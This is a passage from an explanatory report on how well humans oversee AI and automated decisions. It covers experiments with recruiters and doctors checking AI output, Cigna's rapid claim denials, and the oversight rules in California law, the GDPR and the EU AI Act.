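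Each participant judged between one and four outputs in a single sitting, which is a more important limit for the worry about declining attention. Nobody had time to learn that the AI was reliable, grow bored or get used to approving its work. The studies can therefore show who checks less at the start, but not whether anyone checks less after several weeks. Half of the posts in Study 1A and every output in the other five studies were also wrong, a far higher error rate than in a working service system.

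The effect of accountability could also wear off. Wilkins noted in 2019 that nobody knew how long it lasts, because most experiments had been short. A representative who expects questions about every refund in January may expect none by June if no manager has asked any. Occasional real questions would presumably maintain the expectation, but Le and Kunz did not test this.

Workers' own accounts give some support to the idea that accountability prompts checking. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses said they checked AI output not only because they distrusted it, but also because of professional standards and because they might have to answer to outsiders. Missing sources worried them most when the material was going outside the business and someone might ask them to justify a claim. Errors in such material can also do more harm than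 errors in private notes, so the workers may have been responding to the potential harm as much as to the prospect of questions. Time matters too. In a survey cited by Kelley and colleagues, knowledge workers said that a lack of time limited their ability to think critically about AI output.

The closest match to the field experiment that Le and Kunz want took place at Alibaba in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on the company's Taobao marketplace. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard problems, while still serving other customers themselves. These supervisors were "on the loop", meaning that they could take over a chat at any time, and monitoring software passed them chats that seemed to be going wrong.

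With the AI agent, chats were shorter and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but they gave substantially lower ratings for the kinds of chat the agent handled. Workers maintained quality when the software passed them a problem beyond the AI's ability. When it passed them a frustrated customer, they did worse, sending fewer messages and being less active in asking for information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues think the software often handed over these chats too late, when the customer was already hard to win back. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer became too upset, kept up their effort better.

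Alibaba did not vary accountability, but its pay rules gave workers less reason to care about the AI's chats. Pay for those chats depended only on how many workers handled, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. This could have reduced effort on the AI's chats in general, but it does not explain why workers made less effort with frustrated customers than with technical problems, since the same pay rule applied to both.

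The supervisors switched away from their own chats less often and spent less time away from them, so some of the attention that the AI freed went to customers it could not help. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality did not change materially, although the AI was eligible to handle fewer than one chat in ten.

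## Recruiters and doctors checking AI recommendations and drafts

Most of Le and Kunz's participants were playing a role. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua instead hired 181 professional recruiters for what looked like an ordinary freelance job, screening applicants for a large company, and varied the quality of the AI that advised them.

Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications and decided whether to interview each applicant, judging only their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that was always right. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, and learned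 each time whether they were right. The results come from the remaining 32, for which they got no feedback.

Dell'Acqua paid recruiters their usual rate for an hour, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table covers the 162 who passed a simple attention check. Its figures for the AI groups are the averages for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

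| AI's advice | Recruiters followed it | Right decisions | Score including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Bad (75% right) | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Good (85% right) | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's main finding is that recruiters with the good AI were less accurate than those with the bad one. When decisions are scored only as right or wrong, the gap is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The finding depends on a score that also rewards recruiters for being sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. On that score, the gap is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). So the bad AI may have left recruiters with a better sense of when they were right, but the experiment doesn't show that it led them to choose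 better applicants.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. But those with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it is a stretch to say they stopped paying attention. All the groups clicked about eight times per application to open its sections, with no significant differences. The bad AI seems to have made recruiters think longer about the same information, or about whether to believe the recommendation.

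Time pressure is an unlikely explanation, since 44 applications at 30 seconds each take 22 minutes and the recruiters had an hour. Their attention also showed little sign of declining in so short a session. With the bad AI, the extra time fell from 12 seconds in the first 16 scored applications to 8 in the last 16, but accuracy held up.

Collins (2024) raises another problem in *Human-AI collaboration*. The two AIs differed in accuracy, but the instructions also described them differently. They said the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". If the wording made recruiters relax, an employer could fix the problem by describing the AI differently. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

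### Overruling the AI when it was right

Recruiters with the good AI got 74% of decisions right, but would have got 85% right by following it every time. They departed from its advice on about 26 applications in every 100. Given these figures, about 8 of those departures must have corrected a mistake, and about 18 must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The good AI made about 15 mistakes per 100 applications. Recruiters caught roughly 52% of these and let about 7 through, but they introduced 18 mistakes of their own through bad corrections. More attention would have helped them catch more of the 7, but it might also have increased the 18 if it had led them to overrule the AI more often.

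The same calculation for the bad AI gives a catch rate of about 95%. The lower catch rate with the better AI fits Dell'Acqua's argument, but 95% is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. Both rates are rough estimates from averages, and the true difference may be smaller.

Overruling the AI was most clearly harmful when the AI was perfect. Users of the perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience gained 11 percentage points from it, while the others gained 17. With the bad AI, the experienced recruiters gained three points and the others almost nothing. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking more independently, which helps only when the AI's recommendations can be improved.

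### When a better AI can make the joint result worse

Dell'Acqua had predicted the drop in accuracy from a mathematical model, which gives a version of Endsley's automation conundrum in which nobody is bored or deceived. The AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. For suitable applicants, the probability density of the score is *m* × *s*^(*m* − 1), so high scores are more common, and for unsuitable ones it is the mirror image, *m* × (1 − *s*)^(*m* − 1). The number *m* measures the AI's precision. At *m* = 1 the score is worthless, and as *m* grows it approaches certainty. If a share *p* of all applicants are suitable, Bayes' rule gives

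P(suitable, given *s*) = *p* × *s*^(*m* − 1) / [*p* × *s*^(*m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*m* − 1)].

The recruiter can follow the score or check the application. Checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort *k*, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth to the recruiter. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the applicant's probability of being suitable is between *k* and 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.1 and the applicant has a 5% chance of being suitable, the recruiter rejects the application unread, with a 5% risk of being wrong.

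A better AI has two opposing effects. The recommendations that the recruiter accepts unread are more reliable, but the recruiter also accepts more of them unread, and so gives up more of the checks that would have been right every time. Working through the model for a pool in which half the applicants are suitable gives these results:

| Cost of checking (*k*) | AI alone | Applications checked | Right decisions, recruiter and AI together |
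|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% right | 80% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 85% right | 49% | 98.4% |
| 0.3 | 75% right | 40% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 85% right | 20% | 92.9% |

In this example, the better AI lowers joint accuracy by only about half a percentage point when checking takes little effort. It raises joint accuracy when checking takes a lot of effort, because recruiters were already skipping most applications. So even within the model, less effort does not always mean worse decisions.

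The recruiter is also better off with the better AI in both cases, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. The lost accuracy hurts an employer or applicant who cares about the decision but doesn't do the checking. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives as one remedy, which would lower *k* in the model.

The argument depends most on the assumption that checking reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption for simplicity and argues that the tension remains if effort makes people more accurate but not perfect. But effort must add something the AI lacks, and in the experiment recruiters working alone were less accurate than either imperfect AI. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, which follows if mathematical ability is all that matters. But a recruiter who knows that the team needs someone for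 night shifts has information the AI may not have, and recruiters in the experiment were told to ignore all such information.

### Doctors who edited faulty drafts

A doctor who reads an AI's draft reply to a patient usually does know more than the recruiters did, and can often tell that a draft is wrong from the patient's own message. Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice in a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

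- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the one in the child's case. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

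At least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. In the child's case, at least six did. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of checking would have counted these doctors as careful.

The errors also required different skills and knowledge to catch. A doctor can find a misspelt drug name by reading closely, but outdated vaccine advice looks normal to one who doesn't know that the guidance has changed. Primary care doctors should know the warning signs of a clot or ketoacidosis, but they have to work out a diagnosis from the patient's message, and a plausible draft already supplies one. Lack of knowledge might explain why doctors missed the vaccine error, but it is unlikely to explain why they missed all four.

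Medical Economics reports that the researchers blamed automation bias, doctors' tendency to look for confirmation, their failure to consider other diagnoses, and workload. They also suggested that a run of sound drafts caused a vigilance decrement. Complacency would be a better term, since 18 messages is a short session. Nineteen of the doctors called the drafts helpful and 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, which is equally consistent with complacency and over-reliance.

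The simulation does not show which explanation is right. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without the drafts, so to measure the drafts' effect, the researchers would have needed other doctors to answer the same messages unaided. Reading times would have helped distinguish doctors who skimmed from those who read carefully and were misled. No patient was waiting for these replies, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would at work.

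### Time, training and fluency

A randomised trial in Pakistan gives better evidence on time pressure. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

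They had 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes per case, so they were less rushed than a doctor with a full inbox might be. All of them had also completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The time and training were not enough to protect them. However, the comparison group had correct recommendations for every case, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

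A later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again put errors into three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The light may have helped doctors direct their attention, but a red light is also evidence that the recommendation is wrong, so the trial can't show whether they scored higher because they paid better attention or because they had better information. The trial may also overstate how well the method works, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one that AI models tend to make themselves.

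Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

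*Augmentation or erosion?* calls Endsley's concern about fluent AI answers plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists saw a suggested category on a standard scale, with no accompanying prose, and many still followed it. Deference clearly occurs without fluent writing, though fluent writing may make it worse. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong advice in polished and in clumsy wording.

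### What doctors do with drafts at work

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that AI drafts increased doctors' reading time by about 22% across 10,679 replies at UC San Diego Health. If these doctors had approved drafts as readily as many did in the simulation, their reading time should have fallen. The study randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without drafts as a further comparison. Time spent writing did not change significantly, and replies became 18% longer.

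"Reading time" here runs from opening the patient's message to starting a reply, so it includes any time spent on the draft. Doctors evidently did not stop reading because they had drafts. In one exchange that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce, the AI drafted a reply to a patient with elbow pain saying that an X-ray might be necessary. The doctor kept the draft's opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

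A hospital could not have learned this from the messages. By default, the software added a line saying that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the automatically generated text, and it would have added the same line even if the doctor had barely glanced at the reply.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies sent by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases but often deleted nearly all of it, and only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part. For those replies, clinicians took a median of 53 seconds before they began to write, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, so the total time was about the same.

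The extra 19 seconds are enough to read a typical 53-word draft once at an ordinary pace, with a few seconds left to think about it. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they answered with drafts may have differed from the others. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the wide variation in editing as a sign of safe use, but they did not count errors, and Biro's study showed that doctors can edit a draft and still leave a dangerous mistake in it.

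Elsewhere doctors mostly ignored the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a large New York health system used 19.4% of them. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Turnaround was about 7% shorter with drafts, but TechTarget quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft as well as the patient's message more than doubles the reading time. *Poetic or Prosaic?* found that 30 primary care doctors used 11% of the drafts they saw, and that they used fewer over time instead of gradually relying on them more.

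Missed errors do less damage when doctors use few of the drafts. Suppose doctors use 20% of all drafts, use faulty ones as often as sound ones, and miss 65% of the errors in those they use. Then 13% of the faulty drafts lead to a faulty reply. If doctors used 80% of drafts and missed errors at the same rate, 52% would. The real figure may be lower because doctors probably reject the obviously bad drafts first, which leaves the errors that look right.

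These four deployments date from 2023 and 2024, and doctors may have avoided the drafts mainly because they were poor. The problem persists with more recent models. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that test drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three other systems frequently differed from what clinicians would write. If drafts improve enough for doctors to send most of them, the reading times from 2023 will no longer be very reassuring.

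Clinicians who choose to use AI already seem to check its output selectively. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI for documents such as referral letters said they checked 70% of its output line by line. This is their own estimate and may be too high. Those who trusted the AI more checked less. Nearly two thirds of the group had come across at least one clinically relevant error.

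### Whether people improve on the AI

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better with the good AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, which is a common result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

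The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

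Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one won't know which of the AI's answers to overrule, however hard they look. This is a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis compared results and did not measure how people decided. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope to fix oversight with a better display.

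The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, as recruiters do, human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did 0.19 better. That gain was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the loss on decisions. Drafting a reply to a patient counts as creation, but it can also involve a decision, such as whether a sick child needs urgent care.

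The experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests this was not the start of an improvement. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, draws on more recent studies that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

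*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues had only three experiments in which people and AI each handled set parts of the task, and the average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how most human checks on automated decisions work. A clinic could divide the work by having a nurse sort incoming messages by urgency before the AI drafts anything, so that noticing a dangerous symptom would no longer depend on someone questioning a finished reply.

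A check that lowers average performance can still be worth keeping. A doctor who makes 50 good drafts slightly worse but catches one case of ketoacidosis that the AI missed could score below the AI on most measures of quality, yet the clinic should still want that doctor to read the drafts.

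## Insurance claims denied in seconds and the laws that require human review

In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that reported speed the doctors could not have read the claims, whereas those in Biro's simulation had time to read the drafts they approved. The Cigna figures came from internal company documents, and former employees described how the process worked.

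Cigna's system, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used a list of tests and treatments, each paired with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. Software compared the codes on a provider's bill with the list. Cigna paid the claim if they matched; otherwise, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Medical directors signed these refusals electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

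In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so in this case a closer review did not correct the mistake.

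Before PXDX, Cigna paid many cheap claims without review, so the system did not replace careful checking by doctors. Cigna had skipped review because an ordinary refusal required a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, which could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it would otherwise have paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the plan would save money only if refusing a claim took much less work.

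### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna responded that PXDX covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews. The company stressed that patients had already received their care and that in-network providers should not bill them if a claim is denied. A provider who entered the wrong diagnosis code could correct it and resubmit the claim.

If the 94% figure held during those two months, the software handled about five million claims and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor's review. Those payments probably did little harm. The dispute is about the other 300,000, which a doctor was supposed to decide.

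Cigna also called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate, but gave no alternative, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that summarised both sides' positions in a lawsuit. The company said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Even that review would miss an important kind of error. Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a good reason but enters the wrong code. Based on that code, the claim should be refused under the policy, and only the patient's file shows why the test was needed. A medical director who sees only codes cannot spot the mistake by concentrating harder, just as the representative cannot respond to a message about the charger that they never see.

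Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors signed the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He added that, by the patients' account, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request and so could not even oversee the algorithm.

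At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PXDX, because Cigna presented evidence that the system had not handled their claims and they had none to the contrary.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients' lawyers to seek permission to represent everyone in the same position. The court's existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

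### How long a real check would take

At an ordinary reading pace, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Even an alert, rested and skeptical doctor can miss an error at that speed. In the catch-rate formula, *a*, the chance that someone examines the case, is close to zero from the first day, so it can hardly fall further as attention declines.

The average measures how long doctors took, not how long they had, so it does not prove on its own that the process was at fault. A doctor who studied one claim in a hundred for two minutes and clicked through the rest would also average 1.2 seconds. The workload is better evidence. According to Cigna's records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing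 how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, which gave them a reason to hurry with no obvious incentive to check the claims.

The following table estimates the work needed to check 300,000 claims. Apart from the reported 1.2 seconds, the times per claim are assumptions, and each full-time doctor works 320 hours in the two months.

| Time per claim | What a doctor could do | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
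|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | Sign the refusal | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | Compare the codes with the policy | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | Also look in the patient's file for a reason for the test | 25,000 | 78 |
| 15 minutes | Read the file closely and consider the treating doctor's reasons | 75,000 | 234 |

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. The table supports his point about hiring. But if we also assume that a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute check would cost $12.50 and a 15-minute check $37.50, so Cigna could have paid for a real check and kept most of the $135 it expected to save on each refused nerve test.

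How an employer should respond to missed errors depends on whether the worker or the process is at fault. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an hour but used less than half of it, so better incentives could have persuaded them to spend more time on the work. Incentives, warnings about automation bias and planted errors would achieve little with a doctor who has ten seconds per claim. To find out which problem it has, an employer could time a careful check of a few dozen cases and compare the result with the time its staffing allows. If the check takes five minutes and the schedule allows ten seconds, missed errors don't show that the staff are careless.

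### Leaving the patient to find the error

If the doctor's check misses a mistaken denial, it stands unless the patient or provider challenges it. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, or 15,000 appeals for 300,000 denials. If people whose claims were wrongly denied appealed at the same rate as everyone else, appeals could correct at most 5% of the mistaken denials. They probably appeal more often, but former employees said that many patients pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble.

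Cigna has not published how many PXDX refusals it reversed. When a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for that number, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, cited figures from a different part of the business. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans mainly for older people, patients appealed against about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of the refusals they appealed against were overturned, ProPublica reported. People are probably more likely to appeal when they are still waiting for treatment than when they want repayment for a blood test, so we can infer little about PXDX from the appeal rate.

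The 80% also does not mean that four in five of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal can succeed because the provider has supplied missing information. Appeals are rare across the industry. In a report for PBS, Rogin cited federal data showing more than 49 million refusals by US health insurers in 2021, of which customers appealed about 0.2%, or roughly 98,000. An insurer that judges its refusals by the number of appeals will therefore overlook most of its mistakes.

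### What California requires of the doctor

California already allowed only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1120, which added requirements for software starting in January 2025.

Under *California SB 1120* (2024), archived by AGORA, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who makes that decision must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. A medical director who looked only at billing codes and a coverage policy would struggle to meet that standard.

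Cigna's other defences would not help much either. The company maintains that PXDX involves no algorithms or AI, and repeated in its formal answer to the lawsuit that it is not an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). The California law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so what Cigna calls PXDX makes no difference. According to Yoo and Harned in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the law also appears to cover reviews that take place after treatment.

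Software may still approve claims by itself. This limits the work the law adds, since by Cigna's figures doctors would have to review only 6% of the claims that go through PXDX. It also reserves human review for denials, where a mistake would hurt the patient.

California's regulator can fine a health plan that breaks the law, and the Legislature noted in the bill that a wilful violation by a plan would be a crime. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. It requires insurers to check the software's performance periodically, but not to measure how many of its mistakes their doctors catch. An insurer could give doctors access to the full file and still assign them so many cases that they never open it. Federal law also exempts many employer-funded health plans from state insurance rules.

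A refusal sent to a provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This requirement resembles the monitoring accountability that Le and Kunz recommend, since a doctor may have to explain the decision to a colleague. It probably has little effect if providers hardly ever call. Van Terheyden's refusal letter also carried a medical director's signature.

### Europe's ban on "solely" automated decisions

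Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

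Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber, finding that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts.

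Based on ProPublica's reporting, PXDX would probably fail this test too. A medical director had the authority and competence to overturn a denial but did not consider the relevant data. In terms of the catch rate, *c* (the chance that a detected error is corrected) could have been high, while *a* and *d* were close to zero.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which predicts whether someone will repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in customers' legal protection, because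 the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

Under the judgment, the question is how much the software's output determined the decision, rather than whether a person signed it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. An insurer could check its own process the same way, by counting how often doctors depart from the software's recommendation.

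If doctors accept 99.9% of the recommended refusals, they may be approving them without reading them, or the software may be right nearly every time. To find out which, someone has to determine the right answer for a sample of cases without relying on the software or the doctors. The court did not say what percentage would amount to drawing strongly on a score.

### Article 14 of the AI Act and its postponement

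The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

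None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III uses as 2 December 2027. The delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for some other high-risk systems will follow in 2028. As of December 2026, a European bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet with Article 14 of the AI Act.

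Article 14 might not apply to a system like PXDX. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's decisions on claims. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and a list that matches procedures to diagnoses closely resembles such software. Simple software can leave a reviewer with as little to do as advanced AI can, so how advanced a system is does not reliably indicate whether human review is working.

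### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks laws of this kind wrongly assume that people can reliably judge when an algorithm is mistaken. Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them make this assumption, although research suggests that people follow bad advice from algorithms and often make the decision worse when they overrule an algorithm.

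Green also objects that these policies can do harm. A government that promises human oversight can adopt a faulty or contested algorithm more easily, because the promise reassures the public. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the front-desk worker who was supposed to catch it, even though senior officials chose to use the algorithm.

The first objection applies especially to the requirement to remain aware of automation bias. Learning about over-reliance only partly helped Skitka's students, so a law that relies on awareness would leave many errors uncaught.

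The claim that people lack the ability is too strong, because the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions much better than the inexperienced ones. The Cigna case is weak evidence about ability either way, since nobody knows how many wrong refusals its doctors would have caught in five minutes. It supports the second objection much better, because a doctor's signature let Cigna present a refusal as a medical director's judgement when, according to the former employees, software had made the decision.

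Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, rather than have governments simply remove the people. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which could not count a supervisor's presence as a safeguard without evidence that it works.

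### Making oversight something to test

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of this evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions. Officials give reasons, serve limited terms, decide some matters in groups and answer to courts. Laux would apply the same principles to the people who oversee AI. An insurer could rotate its reviewers and have a second doctor decide a random sample of claims without seeing the first decision.

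Unlike Skitka's pairs, the two doctors would work independently. If both spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, twice as long as with one doctor. Having a second doctor review a random 2% of the claims would add only 500 hours to the first check and would still show whether the first doctors were missing a lot.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires the company that builds a system to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on how the employer organises the work. They expect this duty to be hard to enforce, and they want the technical standards that implement the Act to draw on current research about how people work with AI.

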